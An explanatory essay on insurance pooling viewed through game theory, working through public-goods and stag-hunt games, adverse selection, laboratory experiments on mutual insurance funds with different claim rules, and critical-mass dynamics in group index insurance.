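# Insurance as a Public-Goods or Coordination Game, and What Adverse Selection Does to It

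## Pooling risk, and the two games that describe it

In insurance, many people each pay a modest, known sum, called the premium, to compensate the few who suffer a large loss. The people whose payments cover one another's losses form a pool, such as the customers of a company, the staff of one firm, or farming households who promise to help whoever has a bad year. The part of a loss that the insurance pays back is called the cover, and full cover pays back all of it.

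What a member gets out of an insurance pool depends on how likely the other members are to have losses, how much they pay in, and whether they stay. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and two of its standard games fit different kinds of pool. In a public-goods game, each contribution benefits the whole group but costs the contributor more than it returns to them, so everyone is tempted to let the others pay. Members then need some way to make one another contribute. In a coordination game, paying in is worthwhile only if enough others do it too, so a believable sign that they will join may be all that members need.

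### Why people insure

A risk-averse person prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists usually explain this by assuming that an extra dollar matters less the more money a person has, so one large loss hurts more than many small losses that add up to the same amount.

The textbook chapter *Insurance* has a worked example. Someone owns a house worth $1,000,000 and has $10,000 in cash, and the house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down. The expected loss is $1,000, and a payment of exactly that size is the fair premium. An insurer asks $1,100 for full cover. A person who cared only about average wealth would refuse, because the policy costs $100 more than it pays back on average. Now suppose the owner's utility (the number that measures how good an outcome is for them) is the natural logarithm of their wealth:

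- with insurance: ln(1,008,900) ≈ 13.8244
- without: 0.999 × ln(1,010,000) + 0.001 × ln(10,000) ≈ 13.8208

The owner buys, and would do so at any premium up to about $4,650, where the two numbers become equal. This maximum is their willingness to pay, and the part above the fair premium, about $3,650, is their risk premium. The maximum depends a lot on what else they own. With $1,000,000 in the bank, the same person would pay no more than about $1,390.

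Someone still has to bear the risk, but pooling reduces how much each member bears. If n houses each burn down independently with probability p, and each loss is L, the average loss per house has a standard deviation of L × √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, that is about $31,600 for one house, $316 for 10,000 houses and $32 for a million, while the expected loss per house stays at $1,000. A member of a large pool can therefore swap a small chance of ruin for a payment that hardly varies. In *Asymmetric Information*, a set of lectures at MIT, Finkelstein (2025) calls this a free lunch, because most people would rather pay $10 for sure than face a 1 in 10,000 risk of having to pay $100,000.

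Pooling works much better when the risks are independent. If ten thousand houses in one dry valley either all burn in the same fire or don't burn at all, their average loss is no more predictable than the loss on a single house.

### Equilibrium and dominance

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium, as a combination in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy. He proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one if players may randomize among their strategies.

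One strategy dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A strategy that dominates all the alternatives is a dominant strategy. No equilibrium can include a dominated strategy, so if every player has a dominant strategy, the game has exactly one equilibrium and it is easy to find.

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for the players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two arrested robbers each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. Both confess and get five years each, though they would have got two years each if both had stayed silent. Letting them talk beforehand doesn't help, since each would gain by breaking a promise to keep quiet.

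### The public-goods game

With more players and a common pot, much the same problem becomes the public-goods game. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, a survey of the experiments, describes a simple version. Four students get $5 each. Each privately puts some, all or none of it in an envelope, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. A dollar in the envelope thus becomes two dollars, of which fifty cents comes back to the giver and $1.50 goes to the other three. One student's takings look like this:

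| | The other three give nothing | The other three give $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Give $5 | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Give nothing | $5.00 | $12.50 |

Giving nothing pays $2.50 more in both columns, so it is the dominant strategy. If all four give nothing, they go home with $5 each, although they could have had $10.

The general version, as in *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), has n players with an endowment e. Player i contributes c_i and receives

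e − c_i + m(c_1 + … + c_n), with 1/n < m < 1.

A giver gets back m for each unit given (0.5 for the students). The game is a dilemma because m is between 1/n and 1, so the giver loses 1 − m on each unit, but the group as a whole gets back more than one.

Real players contribute more than the theory predicts. Ledyard reports that contributions in a game like the students' are generally between 40% and 60% of the maximum. The average usually falls when groups play repeatedly, but contributions can change very differently from group to group. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Contributions split early into a high path and a low one, and few players moved between them afterwards. Groups in which about 60% of members gave more than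 the norm in the early rounds were very likely to finish with high contributions.

This result is strange if the payoffs are only the money, because giving nothing is then dominant and what the others gave last time shouldn't matter. The most likely explanation is that many people want to give if others give. For them, the game is closer to a coordination game than the experimenter's payoffs imply.

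### The stag hunt

The usual example of a coordination game comes from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, reduces it to two hunters. A hare is worth 3 to the hunter who goes after it, no matter what the other one does. A share of the deer is worth 4, and waiting for a deer alone brings nothing. The payoffs to one of the hunters are:

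| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so there is no dominant strategy, and both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. If the players may randomise, there is a third equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4. Both prefer the outcome in which they hunt stag, but hunting stag is risky because it has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter does the same with a probability above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either animal expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and sensibly hunts hare.

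This gets harder as the group grows. Skyrms quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow while a thousand cannot. If the payoffs stay as above and the hunt fails when anyone is missing, 29 other hunters are enough to push the chance of success below 3/4, even if each is independently 99% reliable.

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, compares a slightly different stag hunt with a Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and someone who cooperates alone gets 1. The games differ only in what a player gets by defecting on a cooperator, which is 2 in the stag hunt and 4 in the dilemma. He illustrates the difference with two men in a rowing boat. In the stag hunt, they sit side by side with one oar each. A man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles, and each is glad to row if the other does.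 In the dilemma, each man has a pair of oars and both are very tired, so each may prefer to rest whatever the other does, even though both would like to be across the lake.

In the public-goods game, the best outcome for the group is not an equilibrium, so somebody has to change the payoffs to reach it or keep it. In the stag hunt, it is one of several equilibria. Once everyone hunts stag, nobody wants to switch, but it is hard to get there from a state in which everyone hunts hare.

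Rules can also turn one game into the other. Skyrms takes the same Prisoner's Dilemma and supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another. He compares a player who always defects with a conditional player, who cooperates until the partner defects and then never cooperates again. Against a conditional player, another conditional player expects a total of 7.5 and a constant defector expects 7. Against a constant defector, a conditional player expects 4 and another constant defector expects 5. These payoffs make the repeated game a stag hunt, in which conditional cooperation has the higher expected payoff for anyone who puts the chance that the partner is a conditional player above two thirds.

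### What counts as best for the group

The social optimum is the outcome with the largest total benefit. For Ledyard's students, the total is $40 if everyone gives and $20 if nobody does. For insurance, the benefit of covering a person is their willingness to pay minus the expected cost of their claims, and the total is the sum of this over everyone insured. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, point out that in the simplest model this difference is the person's risk premium. Every risk-averse person has a positive risk premium, so the optimum is to insure everybody. Running costs can change that. If a policy costs $50 to sell and administer but is worth only $20 more to its owner than the expected claims, it is better not to sell it. When all the members are identical, the social optimum is whatever gives each of them the highest expected utility.

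Insurance can increase the total benefit without making everyone better off. The chapter *Insurance* describes a population in which half the people are low risk, with a 10% chance of losing $100, and half are high risk, with a 30% chance. Their fair premiums are $10 and $30. Suppose that a low-risk person would pay up to $12 for full cover and a high-risk person up to $34. Covering one of each then adds $2 + $4 = $6 to the total. If each pays their own fair premium, both are better off than without insurance. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that helps someone and leaves nobody worse off. If a law instead makes both join at a single premium of $20, the total benefit is still $6, because the single premium only moves money between them, but the high-risk person gains $14 and the low-risk person loses $8. Finkelstein notes that compulsory insurance in general can achieve the largest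 total benefit and still make some people worse off.

### When people know their own risk

Without the law, the low-risk person would stay out at a $20 premium. If nobody knew their own risk, both people would have an expected loss of $20 and would gladly join. But if people know their own risk and the insurer doesn't, only the high risks buy. They cost $30 each on average, so the insurer has to raise the premium to $30 to break even. This is adverse selection, the tendency of higher risks to join and lower risks to stay out when the premium doesn't reflect what people know about their own risk. With many levels of risk, each departure can raise the premium for those who remain and lead the next person to leave, which is called unravelling.

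Insurers also face moral hazard, which means that people take less care once they are insured, for example by driving faster or looking less hard for a new job. Finkelstein describes adverse selection as a problem of hidden types and moral hazard as one of hidden actions. Leaving part of each loss with the insured person reduces moral hazard by giving them a reason to be careful. Compulsory membership reduces adverse selection by stopping low risks from leaving, but it makes nobody more careful. The two problems can overlap. When people put off dental treatment until they have cover for it, the delay is a hidden action, but it also brings people into the pool who are about to make a claim.

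The classic argument about adverse selection, in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), begins with used cars. Suppose that their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, and that only the owner knows x. At a price p, owners sell only if their cars are worth p or less to them. The average car on sale then has quality p/2 and is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys. Nobody will buy at any price above zero, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof thought that medical insurance for Americans over 65 worked the same way. As the premium rises, more of the remaining applicants are people who are sure they will need the insurance. The average applicant is therefore sicker, and the premium may never cover the cost of claims. No company could then afford to sell insurance,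 even if everyone were willing to pay the expected cost of their own cover.

According to CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, two journals rejected Akerlof's paper as trivial and another returned it as incorrect, thirty-one years before he won a Nobel Prize for this work. The paper's logic has held up well, but its evidence on insurance was weaker. It cited a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. Retirement could explain part of that drop, since the most common kind of cover came with a job. Einav and Finkelstein also show that hidden risk doesn't always empty a market, because everyone may still buy insurance at a single premium if people's risks don't differ much or if they dislike risk enough.

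Which game the members of an insurance pool are playing, and whether they will reach the social optimum, therefore depends on how the pool pays claims, how it sets premiums, and who knows what about each member's risk.

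## How the rule for paying claims decides which game members play

The effect of the claims rule is easiest to see in a group whose members all face the same risk and know it. *Voluntary Contributions to a Mutual Insurance Pool* (Lévy-Garboua, Montmarquette and colleagues, 2017) models such a group and tests the model in the laboratory. Each member decides how much to pay into a common fund, which then compensates whoever has a loss. Nobody signs a contract, and the group can't turn away a member who has paid nothing. Such arrangements go back at least to the medieval craft guilds. The researchers have also come across students with a fund for paying one another's fare-dodging fines.

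In the experiment, each of a group's 12 members has 100 tokens and chooses how many to pay into a fund. Four members, picked at random, then lose 100 tokens each. Each member's expected loss, and so the fair premium, is 33.3 tokens. The group's losses always total 400 tokens, whereas a real pool has to be large for its claims to be this predictable. If everyone pays 33.3, the fund can repay every loss in full, and all 12 members end the round with 66.7 tokens. The group gains nothing by paying in more than 400 tokens, because the surplus is lost.

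The researchers compared two rules for paying claims when the fund holds less than 400. Under equal cover, the four unlucky members each get a quarter of the fund, whatever they paid in. Under contribution-based cover, they divide it in proportion to their payments. The two rules create very different games, though both can be defended as fair, since equal cover gives the same help for the same loss and contribution-based cover gives the same help for the same contribution.

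### Equal cover

Let x be one member's payment and X the total in the fund, including x. As long as X is no more than 400, the member ends the round with

- 100 − x if lucky
- 100 − x − 100 + X/4 = X/4 − x if unlucky.

Now suppose this member pays one more token. A lucky member loses the whole token, while an unlucky member gets a quarter of it back. Since the chance of being unlucky is one in three, the expected return on the token is 1/3 × 1/4, or one twelfth of a token.

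Paying nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, even for someone who is very risk-averse. Ordinary insurance can be worth somewhat more than its actuarially fair price because it pays out when money is short, but a token paid into this fund leaves the payer poorer whether or not they suffer a loss.

Members have a strong incentive not to pay. Suppose the other 11 members each pay 33.3, which puts 366.7 in the fund. If the twelfth member also pays 33.3, they end with 66.7 for certain. If they pay nothing, they end with 100 when lucky and 91.7 when unlucky. Every member can make the same calculation, so in the only equilibrium nobody pays and there is no insurance.

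This public-goods game is unusual because nobody multiplies the money in the pot. Each token paid into the fund goes to an unlucky member, and the group ends with 800 of its original 1,200 tokens unless it overpays. The only benefit is that members bear less risk. The table shows the results when everyone pays the same amount. Its last column gives the certain sum that a member would value as much as their uncertain outcome, if their utility is the square root of their tokens.

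| Payment by each member | Unlucky member ends with | Lucky member ends with | Average | Equally good certain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 44.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 66.7 | 61.1 |
| 20 | 40 | 80 | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

For these members, full cover is worth 22 tokens more than no cover. It is the social optimum for any group of identical risk-averse members because it removes all the risk without lowering the average payoff. Risk-neutral members, who care only about the average, would gain nothing from the fund as a group. In standard public-goods notation, the payer's expected return is exactly 1/n, the borderline at which the group gets back only what it puts in.

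The expected return on each token is also 1/n in an equal-cover fund of any size. If m of the n members have losses, each of those members gets back 1/m of every token they paid, and a member's chance of being among them is m/n. A larger pool therefore gives each member less reason to pay, although it spreads risk better.

*Experimental analysis group size and risk sharing* (2005) covers a similar experiment with small and large groups. In each period, participants received a high or a low income with equal probability. They could put any part of it into a group account, which all the members then shared equally. If everyone had put in everything, they would have been fully insured against individual bad luck. In theory, larger groups have more to gain from sharing risk, but their members contributed significantly less than members of small groups. Contributions never came close to the predicted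 level in groups of either size. The study suggests that people with a high income don't fully see the benefit of contributing. A simpler explanation for the difference between small and large groups is that a contributor in a group of n gets back only 1/n of each token, which is less in a larger group.

### Contribution-based cover

Now let the unlucky members divide the fund in proportion to what they paid. If S is the sum of the payments made by the four unlucky members, one who paid x receives

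X × x / S, up to a maximum of 100.

If none of the four paid anything, they share the fund equally.

Suppose that 11 members pay 20 tokens and one pays 10, so that the fund holds 230. If the member who paid 10 is unlucky, they receive 230 × 10/70, or about 33 tokens, while the other three unlucky members get about 66 each. If the member who paid 10 had paid 20, they would have received 60, so paying 10 tokens less reduced their payout by about 27.

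The formula becomes easier to follow if one separates the money that came from unlucky members from the money that came from lucky ones. Each unlucky member gets their own payment back, plus a share of what the eight lucky members paid. When the other 11 members each pay y, a member who pays x ends the round with

- 100 − x if lucky
- 8y × x/(3y + x) if unlucky, as long as the cap of 100 doesn't apply.

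Nobody paying is still an equilibrium. Someone who pays 20 tokens when nobody else pays gets those 20 back if unlucky, since no other unlucky member has a claim on the fund. They end with nothing, just as if they had not paid. If they are lucky, their 20 tokens go to the four unlucky members. A lone payer can lose money but can't gain any cover, so even an extremely risk-averse member has no reason to pay first.

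Once others pay, though, a payment buys real insurance. If everyone pays the same amount, whatever it is, a member who then pays one more token receives 2.5 more tokens when unlucky, a net gain of 1.5, and loses the extra token when lucky. The expected return is 2.5/3, or 0.83 of a token, which is ten times the return under equal cover. The extra token costs the member a sixth of a token on average, but it moves money to the unlucky outcome, when they need it most.

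A risk-neutral member won't pay that price. Their best reply is to pay about 46% of what each of the others pays. If everyone reasons this way, payments fall from 33.3 to 15.5, then 7.2, then 3.3, and continue towards zero. Among identical risk-neutral members, the only equilibrium in which all pay the same amount is the one where nobody pays.

If members are risk averse enough, there are two such equilibria, one in which nobody pays and one in which everyone pays for less than full cover. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues also conclude that there are two, but they place the second at full cover, with everyone paying 33.3. At that point each member ends with 66.7, lucky or not, and the last token paid lowers a member's average payoff while removing almost no risk. A member who cuts their payment to 30 ends with 70 if lucky and 61.5 if unlucky, an average of 67.2. Someone with square-root or logarithmic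 utility prefers that to a certain 66.7.

The paper's numerical check missed this because it compared 33.3 only with a payment of between 9 and 10 tokens. The smaller cut is profitable, but cutting that far is a bad idea for most risk-averse people. A member who pays 10 while the others pay 33.3 ends with either 90 or 24, which is worth only as much as a certain 63.5 to someone with square-root utility. *Individual Responsibility and the Funding of Collective Goods*, an earlier paper on the same experiment by Lévy-Garboua, Montmarquette and Villeval (2007), proves that equilibrium payments lie between zero and 33.3. The proof assumes that the others pay something, so it leaves out the equilibrium in which nobody pays.

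To find the second equilibrium, look for the payment x at which the extra token is just worth its price. An unlucky member then has 2x and a lucky one has 100 − x. If u′ is marginal utility, meaning the value of one more token, the condition is

u′(100 − x) = 0.75 × u′(2x).

With square-root utility, each player pays about 22 tokens and the fund covers 66% of losses. With logarithmic utility, which is more risk-averse, each pays 27.3 tokens and the fund covers 82%. The payment approaches 33.3 tokens as risk aversion increases.

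Contribution-based cover turns the game into a coordination game for sufficiently risk-averse members, though part of the public-goods problem remains. If all 12 could sign a binding agreement, they would still choose to pay 33.3. Without one, they pay slightly less, because some of the benefit of each token goes to others.

A group may also find it easier to leave the bad equilibrium here than in a stag hunt. If the other 11 members each pay one token, the best reply of a member with square-root utility is to pay a little over four. The first few tokens of cover are very valuable to someone who would otherwise end with nothing, and a small payment is enough to claim a share of the fund. Small initial payments are therefore enough to lead the group to larger ones, if members respond to one another as the theory assumes.

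Members might also settle into different roles. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues describe partial equilibria in which 8, 9 or 10 members pay nothing and the remaining few all pay the same positive amount. They argue that paying nothing is dangerous when only a few members do it, because when a non-payer is unlucky, at least one payer probably is too, and in that case the payers take the whole fund. When almost everybody pays nothing, the fund is too small to be worth joining. They argue that between these extremes, both choices can be best replies.

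The paper omits the formal proof, and the payment rule gives a reason to doubt the result. If four members pay 20 tokens each and eight pay nothing, an unlucky non-payer has a 21% chance that the other three unlucky members also paid nothing. The four would then split the 80 tokens equally and get 20 each, but a member who had paid just one token would have collected all 81. When some of the other unlucky members have paid, the single token still brings back more than it cost. Across good and bad luck, it earns about four tokens on average. Non-payers would therefore do better to pay a little, and a lasting split is more likely to be between large and small payments than between payers and non-payers.

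### The experiment

The researchers recruited 144 French-speaking participants, mostly students, for 12 sessions of 12 people, half in Montreal and half in Lyon. Six sessions used equal cover and six used contribution-based cover, and each group played 50 rounds under its rule. Participants started every round with 100 new tokens and couldn't talk to one another. After each round, they learned whether they had been unlucky, how much the fund held, how much it would pay them if they had lost their tokens, and what they had earned. Each euro was worth 300 tokens, and participants earned about 23 euros on average.

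| | Equal cover | Contribution-based cover |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment (tokens) | 8.77 | 15.74 |
| Choices to pay nothing | 53% | 28% |
| Share of losses recovered | 26.3% | 47.2% |
| Lowest and highest session average | 4.13 and 14.35 | 13.11 and 19.81 |

Linking cover to payments nearly doubled what people put in. The results overlapped a little, as the most generous equal-cover group paid more than three of the contribution-based groups. There is still little doubt about the direction of the effect, because with six groups on each side, the session averages would differ this clearly only about 1.5% of the time if the rule made no difference.

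In the first round, payments averaged about 21 tokens under equal cover and 24 under contribution-based cover, a smaller gap than at the end. The equal-cover groups varied widely from the start, while the contribution-based groups all began near the same level. Payments then fell under both rules, because more and more people paid nothing under equal cover and people gave smaller amounts, but kept paying, under contribution-based cover.

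It isn't clear that payments under equal cover were falling towards zero, as the theory predicts. The curve fitted in the 2017 paper levels off at about 7.5 tokens, compared with 14.9 for contribution-based cover. The straight line fitted in the 2007 paper would reach zero at around round 68. Fifty rounds are too few to choose between the curve and the line.

Average earnings were almost identical, at 66.55 tokens a round under equal cover and 66.57 under contribution-based cover, because the fund only moves tokens from one member to another. But earnings were less risky under contribution-based cover, with a standard deviation of 32.9 tokens, compared with 39.0 under equal cover, according to Lévy-Garboua and colleagues. The standard deviation would have been 47.1 without any fund and zero with full cover. Variation in contributions also added to the risk. If everyone in the contribution-based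 groups had paid the average of 15.74 in every round, the standard deviation would have fallen to about 25.

The researchers sorted the participants under each rule into high and low contributors by how often they paid, how much they paid on average and how much their payments varied.

| | Number of people | Average payment | Rounds with a payment, out of 50 | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
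| Equal cover, high contributors | 39 | 14.2 | 37 | 61.8 |
| Equal cover, low contributors | 33 | 2.4 | 8 | 72.1 |
| Contribution-based cover, high contributors | 45 | 20.8 | 45 | 65.7 |
| Contribution-based cover, low contributors | 27 | 7.2 | 22 | 68.1 |

Under equal cover, low contributors earned 10.3 tokens a round more than high contributors, at the high contributors' expense. Under contribution-based cover, the difference was only 2.5 tokens. Paying little was still slightly more profitable on average, as the theory predicts for payments below 33.3, but it left people with much less cover. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues roughly estimate cover at 62.5% for high contributors and 21.7% for low contributors, treating each group as if it insured only itself.

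They describe the split as stable and call it a dual interior equilibrium, meaning that both groups settle at payments between nothing and the fair premium. The differences between people were certainly large and lasting, since the averages cover 50 rounds. The number of groups is less certain. In the 2007 paper, the researchers reported that their method identified 8 to 10 clusters, and that they kept two because two were enough to show the contrast. The participants may well have ranged fairly smoothly from stingy to generous. The sorting used totals for the whole session, so it also can't show whether individuals changed their habits during it.

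Groups recovered only 47.2% of their losses, and the paper treats the uncovered 52.8% as the social loss if everyone is equally risk averse. This overstates the lost benefit, because the first tokens of cover are worth the most. If everyone had square-root utility and paid 15.74 in each round, they would get about 87% of the possible gain from insurance. The actual groups got less than that because their payments were so uneven, but probably well over half.

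### Why the fund ran short

The fund never held enough to cover all the losses under equal cover, and held enough in fewer than 1% of rounds under contribution-based cover. Adverse selection can't explain these shortfalls, because every member had the same one-in-three chance of the same loss, everyone knew it, and nobody could leave the pool.

Under equal cover, the incentives are enough to explain why members paid little. If anything, it is surprising that they paid as much as they did. Many probably wanted to help or hoped that others would follow, as in other public-goods experiments. Low payments are harder to explain under contribution-based cover, where members had good reason to pay substantial amounts.

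Lévy-Garboua and colleagues point out that 33 was not an obvious number to choose. They didn't tell participants that full cover required an average payment of 33 or 34, to avoid suggesting an answer. Zero stands out more on a scale from 0 to 100, which matters in a coordination game because people who can't talk to one another need some way of guessing what the rest will do. Only 4% of payments under contribution-based cover were at the fair amount.

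The lack of an obvious target probably hurt most in the early rounds. Participants knew that the total loss was 400 and that there were 12 of them, and they had 50 rounds to work out that an equal share was about 33. Even those who worked it out had a reason to pay less, since a slightly smaller payment is more profitable when everyone else pays the full amount. A more obvious target might have raised payments for a while, but it wouldn't have changed that incentive.

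The researchers favor the explanation that people differ in how much they dislike risk. In their account, risk-averse participants start out thinking that everyone should pay the fair premium, while risk-tolerant ones see no reason to pay. To support this, they calculate that if 28% of people pay nothing and 72% pay 33.3, the average payment is 24.0, which is close to the actual first-round average of 24.09.

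The match is less impressive than it looks, because the 28% is the share of zero payments over all 50 rounds, and many of those came from people who paid in other rounds. If 72% of people had a norm of paying 33.3, we would also expect more than 4% of payments to be that amount. In the 2007 paper, first-round payments averaged about two thirds of the fair premium in versions of the game with quite different incentives. People may simply start with a moderately generous payment when they don't yet know what the others will do.

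A weaker version of the explanation does fit the later rounds. If each of the other 11 members pays 15.74 tokens, the average in the experiment, the best reply is about 7.3 tokens for a risk-neutral person and about 19 for someone with square-root utility. The low contributors paid 7.2 on average and the high contributors 20.8. This calculation ignores the differences among the other 11, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, ordinary differences in risk aversion are enough to produce a split of about the right size, without anyone being confused or unusually selfish.

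The only direct measure of risk attitudes gives little support to this explanation. Before the session, the Montreal participants could choose between 5 Canadian dollars for certain and a coin toss for 11 dollars or nothing, and those in Lyon had a similar choice in euros. The researchers found no clear pattern linking these choices to payments into the fund. In the 2007 analysis, the relation between the choice and the decision to pay had opposite signs under the two rules. One small gamble is a crude test, and the researchers themselves don't trust it much, but the experiment included no better test of their explanation.

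Participants also reacted to luck in ways the model can't explain. Every draw was independent, so past losses gave them no reason to change their decisions. But under both rules, people who had just suffered a loss were less likely to pay in the next round. Some may have thought another loss was now less likely, which is the gambler's fallacy, or they may have been trying to win back what they had lost. Under contribution-based cover, however, people who had more losses than expected over the whole session tended to pay more, as if they had come to see themselves as unlucky.

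More surprisingly, and unlike in ordinary public-goods experiments, the researchers found no sign that people paid more after a round in which others had paid more. Their own luck seems to have mattered more. If so, coordination is harder, because a group can't move from low to high payments unless its members respond to one another. The evidence is only moderately strong, because a member's best payment changes little when the total changes slightly, and a weak response would be hard to detect among so many other influences.

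### Making members pay for the shortfall

In the games described so far, the unlucky members bear the consequences when the fund runs short. In the 2007 paper, Lévy-Garboua and colleagues also tested two rules under which the fund repays every loss in full and the whole group covers any shortfall afterwards. These sessions brought the total to 288 participants. Paying later added a charge, which represented the cost of raising taxes and ranged from 5 tokens per member for a small shortfall to 33 when the fund was nearly empty.

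Under the uniform levy, everyone pays one twelfth of the shortfall. A token paid in advance reduces the payer's own levy by only a twelfth of a token and usually has little or no effect on the additional charge. This is much the same public-goods game as equal cover, and people played it similarly. The average payment was 10.5 tokens, and people chose to pay nothing 38% of the time.

Under the individual levy, members who paid less in advance pay more afterwards, so everyone ends up paying 33.3 tokens plus the additional charge. Paying less in advance therefore saves nothing and risks increasing the charge. Everyone paying 33.3 in advance is an equilibrium under this rule, even for risk-neutral members, because the fund then covers all losses and members' attitudes to risk don't matter.

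The average payment rose to 27.2 tokens, and participants chose to pay nothing only 14% of the time. The fund could cover all losses in 13% of rounds. Payments held steady over the session, and the share of people choosing exactly the fair amount rose from 7% in the first ten rounds to 12% in the last ten. Under this rule, when the fund had run short, participants who had seen others pay little tended to pay more themselves to avoid the charge.

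The researchers rank the individual levy first, but its members kept an average of 61.7 tokens a round, about five fewer than under contribution-based cover, because they often had to pay the additional charge. They also faced far less risk, with a standard deviation of 9.8 tokens instead of 32.9. A fairly risk-averse person would accept the lower average for that reduction in risk, but a risk-neutral person wouldn't. Under the uniform levy, members kept only 48.3 tokens on average because it guaranteed full cover but gave them little reason to pay for it in time.

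## Insurance bought by groups, and how many must join before joining pays

The funds in the last section could only move money between members. That doesn't help when a drought ruins every farm in a village, because nobody has anything to spare. The village then needs money from outside, usually from an insurer that also covers places with different weather.

An ordinary insurer checks each loss before paying, which is expensive when farms are small and remote. Index insurance avoids this cost by paying every policyholder a fixed sum whenever a public measurement, such as the rainfall at a weather station, crosses a set level. Farmers also can't get a larger payout by neglecting their crops. The drawback is basis risk, the mismatch between payouts and losses. A farmer can lose a crop and receive nothing because the station recorded plenty of rain, or receive a payout after a good harvest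 because the station's readings counted as a drought.

Suppose a household has 100 and a one in five chance of losing 80. An index policy costs 17 and also has a one in five chance of paying 80, so the fair premium would be 16. The index misses half of the household's losses.

| | Chance | Ends with, uninsured | Ends with, insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and payout | 10% | 20 | 83 |
| Loss but no payout | 10% | 20 | 3 |
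| Payout but no loss | 10% | 100 | 163 |
| Neither | 70% | 100 | 83 |

Insurance makes the worst outcome worse, because the household loses both its crop and its premium. If the household's utility is the square root of its wealth, the policy leaves it as well off as having 76.4 for certain, compared with 79.1 without insurance. A perfect index would have guaranteed it 83. Very cautious people have the most to fear from that worst outcome, and *A theory of rational demand for index insurance* proves that an infinitely risk-averse person would buy no index insurance.

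### Sharing the mismatch

A group can reduce basis risk by buying index insurance together and dividing the payouts according to members' actual losses. Neighbours can easily see whose crop has failed. *Group contracts for index based insurance* points out that the insurer also saves money because it has only one contract to write.

Dercon, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *Offering rainfall insurance to informal insurance groups*, show in theory that basis risk makes index insurance and informal sharing complements. The insurance covers the drought that hits everyone, and the group covers the losses that hit only some of its members. This works only if the index misses different members' losses at different times. *Peer-to-Peer Basis Risk Management for Renewable Production Parametric Insurance* (2025) models the possible gain for a set of renewable-energy producers. Pooling their mismatches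 between payouts and losses reduced the volatility of basis risk by 55% on average.

If one rain gauge serves the whole village, everyone receives payouts in the same seasons, so no one has money to spare in the years when members have uncovered losses. *Prospects, dynamics and dilemmas of agricultural insurance*, an article about one of the models below, describes a solution in which members whose payouts exceed their losses put part of the excess into a pool, which later helps members with uncovered losses.

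### How a tipping point arises

Pacheco, Santos and Levin (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective index insurance*, model the group's decision as a threshold game, in which the collective policy pays off only if enough households take part. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of informal risk sharing in collective index insurance*, add transfers between members. Both models use evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread, for instance because people copy successful neighbours, without assuming that households work out an equilibrium.

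A small example with the same ingredients shows what happens. Take groups of ten households like the one above, and treat each household's outcome as an independent draw from the table. Insured members who receive 80 without a loss hand it to insured members whose losses the index missed. Nobody gets more than 80 from the others, and any surplus goes back to the givers. The value of the policy now depends on how many group members have it:

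| Insured households in the group | Equally good certain sum for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76.4 |
| 3 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 78.5 |
| 7 | 79.2 |
| 10 | 80.0 |

An uninsured household stays at 79.1 throughout, so a policy is worth having only in a group with at least seven insured members.

Let x be the insured share of a large population that forms groups at random. The standard description of how x changes is the replicator equation:

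dx/dt = x(1 − x)[f_I(x) − f_A]

Here f_I is the average utility of an insured household and f_A that of an uninsured one. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone does the same thing, since there is then nobody different to copy. Otherwise, the bracket decides the direction. To find f_I, one averages over all the groups in which an insured household might find itself. With u(k + 1) as its utility when k of the other nine also have insurance,

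f_I(x) = Σ C(9, k) x^k (1 − x)^(9 − k) u(k + 1), summed from k = 0 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k households out of nine.

When x is close to zero, nearly every insured household is alone in its group. Its utility is 0.156 lower than an uninsured household's, so households stop buying insurance. When x is close to one, nearly every group has ten insured members, and an insured household's utility is 0.052 higher than an uninsured household's. The difference rises steadily with x and reaches zero at about 64%, where x doesn't change. But if a few households drop out at that point, insurance becomes the worse choice and more follow them, and if a few extra households join, others copy them until everyone has joined. This equilibrium is therefore unstable, and the critical mass is about 64% of the population.

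This has the same structure as a stag hunt with more players, as does the 2021 model by Santos and colleagues. In that model, full adoption is the social optimum, but a minimum share of households must take part before sharing can average out the basis risk and others want to join. In the 2016 model, insurance can likewise spread to the whole population once enough households have it.

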